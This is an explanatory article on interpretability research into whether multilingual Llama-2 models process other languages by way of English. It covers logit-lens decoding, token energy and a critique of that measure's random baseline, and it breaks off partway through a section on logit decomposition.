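# Token energy in multilingual Llama models, and whether decoding to English shows alignment with the output layer

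## How hidden states are turned into words, and three meanings of alignment with the output

Llama-2 is a family of large language models that Meta released in 2023. English made up 89.7 percent of its training text and Chinese about 0.13 percent, yet the models work in Chinese and many other languages. How they do this is an open question. They might process a French or Chinese prompt by way of English. This matters in practice because English grammar, metaphor and emotional associations could then carry over into answers in other languages.

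When Llama-2 is given four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" without one, it supplies 花, the correct Chinese word. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) converted the model's intermediate states into words before the computation had finished. In the middle layers they got "flower", an English word that appears nowhere in the prompt. They also measured the direction of such states, using a quantity they named token energy, and found that the states point only weakly towards the vectors the model uses to score its output words. So the middle layers decode to English with fairly high confidence, while most of each state seems to represent something else. Understanding how both findings fit together requires some knowledge of how a transformer, the type of neural network behind Llama-2, turns a vector into a word.

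### From hidden state to word

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. For each token position the model holds a vector, the hidden state, with 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states at that position and the earlier ones, and adds it on:

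new hidden state = old hidden state + update

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the sum and adds its output back, and what one layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. Different directions in the space can therefore carry different information at the same time, and some of that information may serve only a later layer and have no bearing on the next word. In the large models that Elhage and colleagues examined, the vectors for output words were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which left most of the space free for other uses.

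Three operations turn the last hidden state into a prediction. The first is root mean square (RMS) normalization, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so it becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13), and (30, 40) becomes the same vector. Normalization therefore keeps a vector's direction but discards its original length. Every normalized vector with d entries lies on a sphere of radius √d, which is about 90 for the largest Llama-2 model.

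After dividing, the model multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. The running sum itself does not lie on a sphere. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that hidden states in GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, grow about 4.5 percent longer per layer, or roughly eightfold over its 48 layers. When Wendler and colleagues write that all of Llama-2's hidden states lie on one sphere, they are best read as describing the normalized copies.

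Next comes the unembedding matrix. It has one row per token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector with as many entries as the hidden state: the output token vector for that token. The model takes the dot product of the normalized state with every row, multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The result is one score per token, the logit. Geometrically,

logit = length of state × length of token vector × cosine of the angle between them

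A state that points the same way as the vector for "flower" gives "flower" a high logit. A component at right angles to that vector contributes nothing to the logit, however long it is. If a component were at right angles to all 32,000 rows, it could not affect the prediction at that point, though later layers could still compute with it. In Llama-2, no direction is at right angles to every row, but the rows are spread unevenly, so some directions affect the logits much less than others.

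Finally, the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities sum to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A lead of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as likely as another, and a lead of 5 makes it about 148 times as likely, so modest differences in logits can make one token nearly certain.

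Entropy measures how spread out the resulting distribution is. It is the negative sum, over all tokens, of each token's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, and it is measured in bits. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, one bit when the probability is split evenly between two tokens, and about 15 bits when it is spread evenly over Llama-2's whole vocabulary.

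### Decoding before the last layer

Hidden states have the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can apply the final normalization and the unembedding to a state from the middle of the model. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. It treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. The early layers of GPT-2 often gave nonsense. Later layers gave plausible guesses, which often settled near the final prediction well before the last layer.

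It is not obvious that the logit lens should work. A model could rotate its hidden states at every layer, undo the rotation whenever it used them, and still compute exactly the same outputs, but the logit lens would then show gibberish. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why trained models mostly don't do this. Each layer adds its update to a running sum, which makes leaving the hidden state as it is the easy default, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons suggest a tendency but don't guarantee that a middle layer uses the same directions as the output.

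The original post also included the caveat that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". In one of its examples, GPT-2 received a text in which the word "plasma" was due to appear a second time after the same phrase. GPT-2 predicted the repeat correctly, but the lens ranked "plasma" low at that position until the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word in order to copy it, but in a form that the unembedding could not turn into "plasma" at earlier layers.

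Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found more serious problems with the logit lens in other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution differed from the model's average final distribution by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. The logit lens can therefore be biased towards certain tokens regardless of the prompt.

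A general bias towards English probably doesn't fully explain why "flower" appears, because it would produce common English tokens on every prompt, not the translation of the particular French word. But it could still exaggerate the lead of "flower" over 花, so the size of that lead is less certain than its existence.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. For each layer, it learns an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that is applied before the unembedding and trained to make the decoded distribution match the model's final one as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens better at predicting the output but a poor tool for studying latent language, meaning the language that a probe assigns to a model's intermediate states. If the final answer is 花, the training target favours converting a middle-layer "flower" into 花, which would remove the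 English signal. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for this reason. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) later compared the two lenses on the same prompts and found that the tuned lens shifted probability away from English and towards the languages of the task.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to correct for changing directions without that target. The lens replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect on the model's present and future outputs, computed over a thousand prompts. A token scores highly if the state tends to make the model produce it at some point, not necessarily at the next position.

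### Alignment as agreement of direction

Here, "alignment" means that a hidden state points in a similar direction to the output token vectors. This differs from its usual meaning in writing about AI, which is that a system's aims agree with human ones. Even in this narrow sense, the word covers three different properties.

A state has *decodability* if the unembedding, applied early, gives high probability to a meaningful token. The logit lens tests for this directly. *Concentration* means that most of the state's squared length lies in directions that the unembedding reads strongly. Token energy is an attempt to measure this geometric property. *Use* means that later layers compute with the same component that the unembedding reads. To establish use, a researcher has to change that component and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In their survey *Understanding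 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that decodability does not establish use, because a decoded token shows at most that the information can be recovered from the state, and the model may never use it.

A toy model with two-dimensional hidden states shows how much the three meanings of alignment can differ. Let the vocabulary consist of two tokens, "flower" with the output vector (1, 0) and 花 with (−1, 0). If we leave out normalization to keep the numbers round, the logits depend only on the first coordinate. Suppose the hidden state after a middle layer is (3, 9). The logits are then 3 for "flower" and −3 for 花, and the softmax gives "flower" 99.8 percent, so the state is highly decodable. But the squared length of the state is 9 + 81 = 90, and the first coordinate supplies only 9 of it. Concentration fails because the other nine tenths comes from the second coordinate,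 which does not affect the logits.

Suppose one more layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The state becomes (−6, 9), the logits become −6 and 6, and the model outputs 花. If the first coordinate had been set to zero before this layer, the state would have become (−9, 9), which gives 花 by an even wider margin. So alignment in the sense of use also fails, because "flower" could be decoded but the last layer did not use it. The "flower" component only stayed in the running sum, where it slightly reduced the margin for 花.

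A different last layer could subtract three times the first coordinate from the first coordinate. Since 3 − 9 = −6, the state again becomes (−6, 9), and the model outputs 花 with the same probability as before. But setting the first coordinate to zero now leaves (0, 9), which makes the two words equally likely. This layer does turn "flower" into 花, using a coordinate that accounts for a tenth of the squared length. The two models have identical hidden states on the original input, so all their logit-lens readings and geometric measurements are also identical, and only the intervention distinguishes them.

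### English words, or concepts near English words

The toy models are crude versions of two pictures of what goes on in Llama-2.

One view is that the middle layers hold English words. The model in effect translates "fleur" into "flower", works with that, and translates the result into Chinese at the end. Wendler and colleagues quote a popular version from a 2023 news article, in which the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". This is plausible, because users have found that translating a prompt into English first often improves the answer, and a model trained on little Chinese text could well have learned to do something similar.

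The other picture, which Wendler and colleagues favour, is that the middle layers hold concepts that belong to no particular language. The state for "fleur" represents the idea of a flower, along with information about the context and the language the answer should be in. It decodes to "flower" because training on so much English left the output vector for the English word closer to the concept than the vector for the Chinese word. English would still be privileged on this account, since the concepts themselves would be biased towards it, but the model would not produce an English word in the middle layers and then translate it.

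Under both pictures, the logit lens will show "flower", so decodability does not distinguish between them. Low concentration fits the concept picture better, since a state that holds much besides a word should point mostly away from the word vectors. It does not rule out the English-word picture, because a small component of the state can determine the output by itself, as it does in the toy model with the second version of the last layer. The rest of the vector could hold the position in the sentence, the format of the prompt, or leftovers that no later layer needs, rather than a concept.

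The pictures differ most clearly in how the model uses the component that decodes to English. If the model translates from English, changing that component should change the Chinese answer. If it works from concepts, removing the component should do limited damage, and content moved from a prompt in one language to a prompt in another should come out in the language the second prompt calls for. A mixture is also possible. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found that in three newer models a default signal for English output takes effect one layer before the content does, which would make "English" and "flower" separate components of the state.

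## The Llama-2 study that found English decoding with low token energy

Both accounts are based on one set of experiments, which Wendler and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL presented in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested whether Llama-2 uses English internally as an intermediate step.

They ran all three sizes of Llama-2, which have about 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively. To save memory, they used 8-bit quantization, which rounds most of a model's weights to eight-bit numbers.

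*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, reports that German makes up 0.17 percent of the training text, French 0.16 percent, and Russian and Chinese 0.13 percent each. Another 8.38 percent has no identified language, and part of that is program code. The corpus has two trillion tokens, so even 0.13 percent amounts to 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese. Meta nevertheless warned that the models' performance outside English "remains fragile", so the experiments needed fairly easy tasks.

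### Prompts with one obvious next word

The logit lens gives probabilities for tokens, and tokens carry no language label. The token "an" is common in English, French and German. To identify the language, Wendler and colleagues wrote prompts for which the next word is obvious and belongs to only one language.

The translation task uses prompts like the one with "fleur", in which each line pairs a word with its translation and the last line stops at an opening quotation mark. The repetition task has the same layout, but each line repeats the same word, so the model only has to copy. In the cloze task, which is a little harder, the model sees two solved examples and then has to fill in the blank in a new sentence, such as one about something that grows in gardens and is often given as a gift. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and DeepL translated them into the other languages.

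The group started from Chinese, which has no spaces between words and has many words that Llama-2 stores as a single token. They searched the vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translation is also a single token, and found 139, mostly nouns. They then translated the list into German, French and Russian and dropped every word that starts with the same token as its English counterpart. For example, they dropped the French "photographier" because "photo" also begins "photograph", so a high probability for "photo" would not show whether the model was predicting French or English. This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

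For translation into Chinese, the source words do not need this filter, and the main results pool 353 prompts (120 from German, 118 from French and 115 from Russian). The Chinese repetition and cloze tasks have 139 prompts each. The group always decoded the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

### How tokens count towards a language

A word can start with more than one token, because Llama-2 can often split the same string in several ways. The study therefore adds up all the possibilities:

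probability of a language = total probability of all tokens that can begin the correct word in that language

For English "flower", the sum covers "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", each with and without a leading space. For 花, it covers the character's own token and a token for a single byte, since Llama-2 can spell out a Chinese character as three bytes. The probabilities for English and Chinese need not add up to one, because the model may assign some probability to tokens that begin neither word.

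This count is generous because the token "f" begins many words besides "flower", and the first byte of 花 is also the first byte of about 4,000 other characters. It is also strict, because it accepts only one translation per word. "Shop" in French could be "magasin", "boutique" or "commerce", and a state that favours one of these is not counted if the list contains another. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, replaced the single translations with sets of synonyms.

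It is hard to tell which language gains more from these two errors, but they probably don't account for the main result. West, a co-author of the study, says in the ETH Board's news article *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?* that before the final layer the model's top prediction was usually the English translation itself. Stray probability on "f" would not make the translation the top prediction.

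### English first, then the target language

On the translation and cloze tasks, all three model sizes show the same pattern. During the first half of the layers, the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent both have almost no probability. Around the middle layer, the English word's probability rises steeply. It then declines while the Chinese word's probability slowly increases, overtakes it and rises sharply over the last five layers. The order is the same when the target language is German, French or Russian, with noise in the early layers, English in the middle and the target language at the end.

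The entropy of the whole distribution starts at about 14 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 16,000 tokens. It falls sharply just as the English word's probability rises, then stays low except for a slight rebound when probability moves from English to Chinese. This rebound is expected if the two words share the probability for a few layers.

These curves are averages over prompts, so they would show a gradual change from English to Chinese even if each prompt switched abruptly, as long as the prompts switched at different layers. The slow rise of the Chinese curve in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that the hidden states for any single prompt contain both words in gradually changing proportions.

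Wendler and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of tokens and hidden states for German-to-Chinese translation in the 70B model. Each hidden state sits near the tokens to which the logit lens gives high probability. The English and Chinese words formed separate clusters, and the hidden states passed the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one in later layers.

In the map, a state that decodes to "flower" also seems to favour English words in general over Chinese ones, which the curves for single words don't show. The state could carry a signal for "English" in addition to the content. The pattern could also come from the logit lens's general bias towards certain tokens, since the map is made from the same decoded probabilities and isn't an independent check on them.

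The decoding result also holds beyond the original word lists. Bayazit and colleagues, also at EPFL, later applied the same token count to Llama-2-7B on 16,146 translation prompts in nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. English words often kept a relatively high probability across the layers, even though English was never the source or target language.

### Copied words, tokenization and two further checks

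On the repetition task, the probability of the English word rose first in German, French and Russian, although its lead was smaller than on the other tasks. This is surprising because the model could in principle copy a German word without knowing what it means. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model has to understand the prompt to recognize that the task is to copy, and that it does this in a region of the space close to English. This is possible, but they did not test it.

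Chinese was the exception. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of that word rose together with that of its English equivalent, or faster.

The study's explanation is tokenization. The Chinese words were chosen so that each was a single token, but only 55 percent of the French words, 43 percent of the German words and 13 percent of the Russian words had their own token. The model may be able to copy a single-token word directly, whereas it may first need to assemble a word split into several pieces into a meaningful unit. On this account, a vocabulary built mainly around English harms other languages in two ways: it splits their words into more pieces, so text takes longer to process, and it pushes the computation through an English-leaning stage.

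The evidence for this is weak because it comes from comparing four languages that also differ in script, amount of training text and how the group chose the words. Comparing single-token and multi-token words within German would isolate the effect better.

The study's Estonian results also fit poorly with the tokenization explanation. In response to reviewers, the group ran Llama-2-7B on 99 Estonian words. Estonian is so rare in the training text that Meta's list of languages, which goes down to 0.005 percent, omits it. Only one of the 99 words is a single token, so the explanation would predict a strong English phase. But in the repetition task Estonian behaved most like Chinese, and the Estonian word was already ahead of the English one in the intermediate layers.

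So Llama-2 can produce a word without going through English even when the word has no token of its own. Perhaps Llama-2 has so little information about Estonian words that it copies their pieces without connecting them to a meaning. Bayazit and colleagues make the related point that copying in general lets the model reproduce a form already in the prompt without having to find a word for a concept.

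Llama-2-7B succeeded less often at translating into Estonian than into the other languages, but the correct English word still appeared in the intermediate layers and the Estonian word only in the final ones. On the Estonian cloze task, the model's success rate after the last layer was zero, although the correct Estonian word had slightly more than zero probability in the intermediate layers, where the lens decodes to English. The group thought that synonyms, or examples written by human experts, might have raised the score. The cloze result is therefore weak evidence about how Llama-2 processes Estonian, and the translation result is stronger evidence.

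The second check ran the three Chinese tasks on Mistral-7B, a model from outside the Llama family, and the results were consistent with those for Llama-2. Wendler and colleagues took this as a sign that their findings are universal, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one additional model of the smallest size tested. The result does make it unlikely that the English phase is specific to Llama-2's weights.

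### Energy stays flat while English appears

Everything so far concerns decodability. The group then turned to the geometry of the hidden states and measured their token energy. Roughly speaking, this compares how closely a state's direction agrees with the output token vectors, averaged over the vocabulary, with how closely those vectors agree with one another. The main results are for the 70B model translating into Chinese. Here the authors divide the 80 layers into three phases:

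| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language | Proposed stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none | input space |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English | concept space |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese | output space |

All but the last column report measurements. The last column is the authors' interpretation.

Between the first and second phases in the table, entropy falls from 14 bits to one or two, which is like going from about 16,000 equally likely tokens to between two and four. The model goes from no usable prediction to a fairly confident English one, but the token energy hardly changes. So "flower" can become decodable without the hidden state turning towards the output token vectors as a whole.

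The entropy is low from around layer 40, but the energy rises only around layer 70, near the point where the prediction changes from English to Chinese. This gap suggests that confident decoding and high energy are not signs of the same thing.

The rise in energy and the change of language only roughly coincide. The third phase begins ten layers before the end, while West, in the ETH Board article, says Chinese overtakes English in the last four or five layers. So the energy may start to rise a few layers before Chinese becomes more probable than English. That would fit a process in which the model first prepares the state for output and the Chinese word then becomes the most probable, but averages over prompts aren't enough to establish the order.

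The 20 percent figure also does not describe middle layers in general. For translation into Chinese, the energies that Wendler and colleagues plot in the appendix lie roughly between 25 and 35 percent in the 7B model and between 10 and 20 percent in the 13B model, so they do not increase or decrease steadily with size. The target language seems to matter as well, since the 70B plots for translation into English extend to about 40 percent. Wendler and colleagues describe all of these plots as consistent with their account. The plots can support comparisons between layers of the same model on the same task, but a percentage from one model is weak evidence about another.

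The highest energy in the table is only about 30 percent, at layer 80, where the model is about to produce the Chinese word and no later layers use the hidden state. The model can evidently predict a word from a state whose energy is well below 100 percent. Low energy in the middle layers is therefore weaker evidence that those states are mostly about something other than words. The increase from 20 to 30 percent is better evidence that something changes, because it compares the same measure at different layers.

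### The proposed concept space

Wendler and colleagues propose a model that would explain these measurements. It divides the whole computation into three stages, one for each phase.

In the first stage, the model builds a better representation of the input by joining the pieces of split words and combining words into larger units of meaning. These steps don't directly predict the next word, so the hidden states are only weakly aligned with the output token vectors, and the logit lens gives a nearly uniform distribution over tokens.

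Under the concept interpretation, the hidden states in the second stage lie in a concept space that leans towards English. The entropy drops because each state is closer to the tokens that can express its concept, in any language, than to other tokens. The token energy stays low because the state also encodes the context and the language of the answer.

In the third stage, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language. It discards information irrelevant to the next token, so a larger share of what remains points towards the output token vectors, and the token energy rises.

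Earlier studies of models such as mBERT, which encode text in many languages but do not generate it, had already suggested that the early layers are language-specific and lead into a more language-neutral space. The Llama-2 study added an explanation of how such a space could look English through the logit lens without consisting of English words.

The paper illustrates this with a three-dimensional sketch. Hidden states and token vectors all lie on a sphere, with the token vectors on its equator. The left-right axis represents language, with English on the left and Chinese on the right. The front-back axis represents the concept, which in the sketch is sweetness, and the vertical axis represents everything else. A hidden state starts at the north pole, at right angles to every token vector. It rotates first towards the concept and then along the equator to the Chinese word.

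An example with invented coordinates shows why the English word comes up before the hidden state reaches the Chinese one. Let the first coordinate be language, the second sweetness and the third everything else. Suppose the English word for "sweet" has the vector (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and the Chinese word has (0.96, 0.28, 0). Both vectors have length 1, but the English one has the larger sweetness coordinate. The hidden state starts at the north pole, (0, 0, 1), where its cosine with both words is zero. It then moves to (0, 0.6, 0.8), which adds sweetness but leaves the language coordinate at zero. Its cosine is now 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with the English word and 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.17, with the Chinese word, so the English word gets the higher logit. When the state reaches (0.96, 0.28, 0), its cosine is 1 with the Chinese word and −0.6 with the English word.

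The sketch shows that English can be decoded from a state with no English component, but not that Llama-2 works this way. The sphere has some basis in measurement, since the output token vectors have similar lengths (mean 1.52, standard deviation 0.23). The three axes do not, because the study did not identify a direction for language or for any concept in the model's 8,192 dimensions.

The sketch also fits the energy curve imperfectly. Moving from the pole towards the concept brings the hidden state closer to the token vectors, so the energy should rise between the first phase and the second, but it was about 20 percent in both. The paper describes the early states as largely orthogonal to the output token space and the middle states as no longer orthogonal to it, but it bases this on the drop in entropy. Token energy alone would not distinguish a state at layer 30, which decodes to no particular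 token, from one at layer 60, which decodes to "flower". The two measurements would be consistent if the state turned slightly towards a few relevant tokens, by too little to show up in an average over the vocabulary.

### What the authors concluded, and what they left open

Wendler and colleagues conclude that English can count as a pivot, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". They present this account as a conceptual model consistent with their observations. West is equally careful in the ETH Board article, introducing the English-leaning concepts with "we theorize".

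That caution is appropriate because several parts of the account go beyond the measurements. Low energy doesn't show what the rest of each state contains. The proposal that it holds the context and the target language is reasonable, since the model must keep that information somewhere, but the study did not test this. The measurements also don't establish that the third stage discards irrelevant information, because energy would also rise if the model kept everything and added a large component in the direction of the answer.

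The cause of the English bias is also unresolved. All three Llama-2 models share a training mix, so the study could not test whether the middle layers change with the amount of English in it. The authors proposed testing this with versions of Llama-2 that other developers had trained further on different languages, and with vocabularies less centred on English.

The paper lists further limits. The tasks are simple and artificial, and the analysis stops at a single token, so it shows little about how the model composes a sentence or handles a culturally sensitive question. The method needs access to a model's weights, which rules out most commercial systems. The paper also reports only a limited understanding of the concept space's structure in its original dimensions, and acknowledges that the logit lens misses information that only later layers use.

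A semantic pivot could affect answers in subtler ways than making their phrasing more English. For example, it could merge two ideas that English covers with one word but another language keeps apart. The authors suggest borrowing tests from psycholinguistics, which has found that a concept can have different emotional associations in different languages. They ran no such tests, so the study gives a reason to look for this bias in the model's answers but no evidence that it occurs.

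Finally, the study only observed hidden states, without changing them. Dumas and colleagues, who include all four original authors, later acknowledged that logit lens evidence is not causal and used activation patching for that reason.

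## What token energy measures, and why a low value can coexist with confident English decoding

At layer 60 of Llama-2-70B, the state typically decodes to the right English word with fairly high confidence, but its token energy is only about 20 percent. These figures are compatible because token energy compares averages over the entire vocabulary, whereas the softmax depends on gaps between the few leading scores. Token energy therefore doesn't measure the share of the state that bears on the next word. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a very small change of angle can make a gap between leading scores decisive.

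Wendler and colleagues published the formula for token energy and several facts about the unembedding matrix. The baselines, odds and worked examples below are calculated from those facts and do not appear in their paper.

### The formula

The calculation starts by rescaling every output token vector to length 1. It then takes the cosine between the hidden state h and each of the 32,000 token vectors, squares it and averages over the vocabulary. Dividing by the same average among the token vectors themselves gives the squared token energy:

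E(h)² = average of cos²(h, token) ÷ average of cos²(token, token)

The energy is the square root of this ratio. The denominator scales the ratio so that the squared energies of the 32,000 token vectors average exactly 1. A typical token vector therefore has an energy of about 100 percent.

Squaring the cosines discards their sign, so a state that points away from the vector for "flower" gets as much energy from that vector as a state that points equally strongly towards it. However, the first state makes "flower" less likely, while the second makes it more likely.

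A more compact version makes the formula easier to analyse. For a token vector u of length 1, the outer product uuᵀ is the square table of all products of two entries of u. Let C be the average of these tables over the vocabulary, and let h also have length 1. Then

E(h)² = hᵀCh / tr(C²)

Here hᵀCh is the mean squared cosine between the state and the token vectors, and the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

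The matrix C has one set of perpendicular axes, its eigenvectors, that describes how the token vectors spread through the space. There are 8,192 of them in the 70B model. Let λ₁ be the share of the token vectors' combined squared length that lies along the first axis, λ₂ the share along the second, and so on, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the corresponding shares for the hidden state. Both sets of shares add up to 1, and the formula becomes

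E(h)² = (λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + …) / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

So a state has high energy when most of its squared length lies along the axes where the token vectors have most of theirs.

### Why 20 percent is not a share of the state

Wendler and colleagues introduce the measure with a hypothetical case in which the token vectors occupy only part of the space, the "token subspace". If they filled a subspace of k dimensions evenly, each λ would be 1/k inside it and zero outside, and the squared energy would equal the share of the state's squared length that lies inside. An energy of 20 percent would then mean that 4 percent of the squared length lies in the token subspace. The increase to 30 percent in the last layers would raise that share to 9 percent.

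Llama-2's token vectors don't fit this case, because they span all 8,192 dimensions. The paper describes their spread using principal components, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the token vectors vary along them. The first 25 percent of the components account for 50 percent of the variance, and the first 54 percent account for 80 percent, leaving 20 percent for the remaining components.

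Variance declines gradually across the spectrum, averaging about 4.6 times as much per component in the top quarter as in the bottom 46 percent. Logits scale with the square root of the variance, so a state confined to the bottom group would still produce logit differences between tokens almost half as large as those produced by a state of the same length in the top quarter. Apart from a small group at the very end of the spectrum, no clear boundary separates directions that matter for the output from directions that don't.

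When the spread is uneven, the energy no longer measures the share of a state that lies in the token subspace. In a two-dimensional model with λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.1, the token subspace is the whole space, so every state lies completely inside it. Yet a state along the second axis has a squared energy of 0.1/0.82, or an energy of 35 percent, while a state along the first axis has an energy of 105 percent.

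Wendler and colleagues interpret the low values as a sign that much of each state points in directions "largely orthogonal to output token embeddings". In a sense this is true of almost any vector. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√8192, or about 0.011, so they are within a degree of perpendicular. The measured energy is evidence about Llama-2 in particular only if it differs from that of a random direction.

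### What a random direction would score

A random direction has, on average, an equal share of its squared length along each of the d axes, so every s is 1/d. Since the λs add up to 1, the numerator becomes 1/d, and

E(random)² = 1 / (d · tr(C²))

With thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction scores close to this average, which depends only on how evenly the token vectors are spread. If they are spread perfectly evenly, tr(C²) is 1/d and a random direction scores 100 percent, the same as a token vector. The more they are concentrated along a few axes, the lower a random direction scores.

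The published spectrum puts an upper limit on this baseline. The most even arrangement that fits it has three flat steps: a quarter of the axes have 2 times the average variance, the next 29 percent have 1.03 times, and the last 46 percent have 0.43 times. This makes d · tr(C²) about 1.40, so a random direction would have a squared energy of 0.72 and an energy of 85 percent. The real spectrum also declines within each step, which can only lower the figure.

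If the baseline were near 85 percent, a measured energy of 20 percent would mean that the middle-layer states were far less aligned with the token vectors than expected by chance. The model would have to be moving them away from those vectors.

But this calculation assumes that the token vectors have no common lean. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean vector before it looks at the spread, so the published spectrum probably contains no information about the mean. Suppose the token vectors all lean slightly in one direction, with an average cosine of c between pairs. The mean of the unit-length vectors then has a squared length of c, and tr(C²) increases by about c². With c = 0.05 that is 0.0025, about fifteen times the contribution of everything else, because the rest of the spread is divided among thousands of axes. A barely noticeable lean therefore dominates the denominator:

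| Mean cosine between token vectors | Calculated energy of a random direction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 67% |
| 0.02 | 46% |
| 0.05 | 21% |
| 0.10 | 11% |

These values are slight overestimates because they use the three-step spectrum. A random direction would score 20 percent if the mean cosine were about 0.054. If the mean cosine is lower than that, Llama-2's middle-layer states have less energy than a random direction, and if it is higher, they have more. Wendler and colleagues report neither the mean cosine nor a random baseline, so their paper alone doesn't show whether 20 percent is low.

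The baseline also changes with the model's width and the shape of its unembedding matrix. This may partly explain why the 7B, 13B and 70B models had such different energies for the same task.

### How strongly Llama-2's token vectors lean together

Token vectors in trained language models usually lean in a common direction. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that token vectors spread almost evenly around their own centre, but the centre lies away from the origin. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes this shift to training. Each training step pushes the vectors of all the wrong tokens in a similar direction. Adam, the standard training algorithm, adjusts the step size separately for each vector, which keeps these pushes from cancelling.

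The best published sign of a strong common lean in Llama-2's token vectors is in Cancedda (2024), *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*. Cancedda computed the singular values of the unembedding matrix, which measure how strongly it amplifies each direction. In all three model sizes, one singular value was much larger than the rest, and the token vectors' positions along the corresponding direction closely followed token frequency. A strong common lean would produce this pattern, although the paper gives no figure for the lean's size.

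The only published cosine statistic comes from a blog post, *Inside LLaMA 2* by landrewwray (2023), and concerns the input vectors of the 7B model. Their inner products were positive for 81 percent of token pairs. If the cosines are roughly bell-shaped, their mean is about 0.9 standard deviations above zero. The standard deviation should be at least 0.016, the value expected for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so the mean would be at least 0.014. The post describes the output vectors as similar in structure, and its one worked example with them implies a cosine of about 0.04 between "red" and "big". Two common English adjectives probably have a higher cosine than an average pair, so this example doesn't give the mean either.

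Results from other models can't supply the missing information because the models differ too much. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, found that the largest singular value of the unembedding was 1.9 times the second in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 5.9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If all rows of the unembedding had the same length, the published values would limit a random direction's energy to about 32 percent in Gemma, 43 percent in Qwen and 95 percent in GPT-OSS.

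The entropies in the Llama-2 study allow a rough check on the 70B model. Its states have a length of √8192, or about 90.5, and its token vectors have an average length of 1.52, so a logit is about 138 times the cosine between a state and a token vector. A random state would have logits with a standard deviation of about 1.5. For bell-shaped logits, entropy in bits falls short of its maximum by 0.72 times the squared standard deviation, so a random state would have an entropy of about 13.3 bits. The early layers have about 14 bits, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.16, or three quarters of the random value. Their token energy should then be at least three quarters of the random baseline. Since their energy is about 20 percent, the baseline would be 26 percent or less.

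The early and middle states have about the same energy, and on this estimate it is roughly that of random directions. But the estimate is sensitive to the entropy. If the entropy were half a bit higher or lower, the limit would move to 38 or 21 percent. Together with Cancedda's result, the estimate makes a baseline near 85 percent unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether the measured 20 percent is above or below chance.

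Token energy also depends on how the study treated the learned gain that the model applies after normalization. Applying the gain to the state and folding it into the unembedding matrix give the same logits but different cosines. For example, the normalized state might be proportional to (0.6, 0.8), with a gain of (1, 3) and a token vector of (1, 0). Folding the gain into the token vector leaves it at (1, 0), and its cosine with the state is 0.6. Applying the gain to the state instead gives (0.6, 2.4), which lowers the cosine to 0.24. The dot product is 0.6 in both cases, so the logit is unchanged.

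Cancedda folds the gain into the matrix, as do Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Wendler and colleagues don't say whether they did. They place the hidden states on a sphere of radius √d, which is where the states lie before the gain is applied, so the matching token vectors would be those with the gain folded in. The calculations here assume that the length of 1.52 refers to these vectors. If it refers to vectors from the raw matrix, and the gain doubles the length of a typical state, the limit rises from 26 to 52 percent.

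### Energy that the softmax ignores

The common lean causes a second problem, which would remain even if the baseline were known. Each logit has two parts:

logit = (mean token vector · state) + (token vector's difference from the mean · state)

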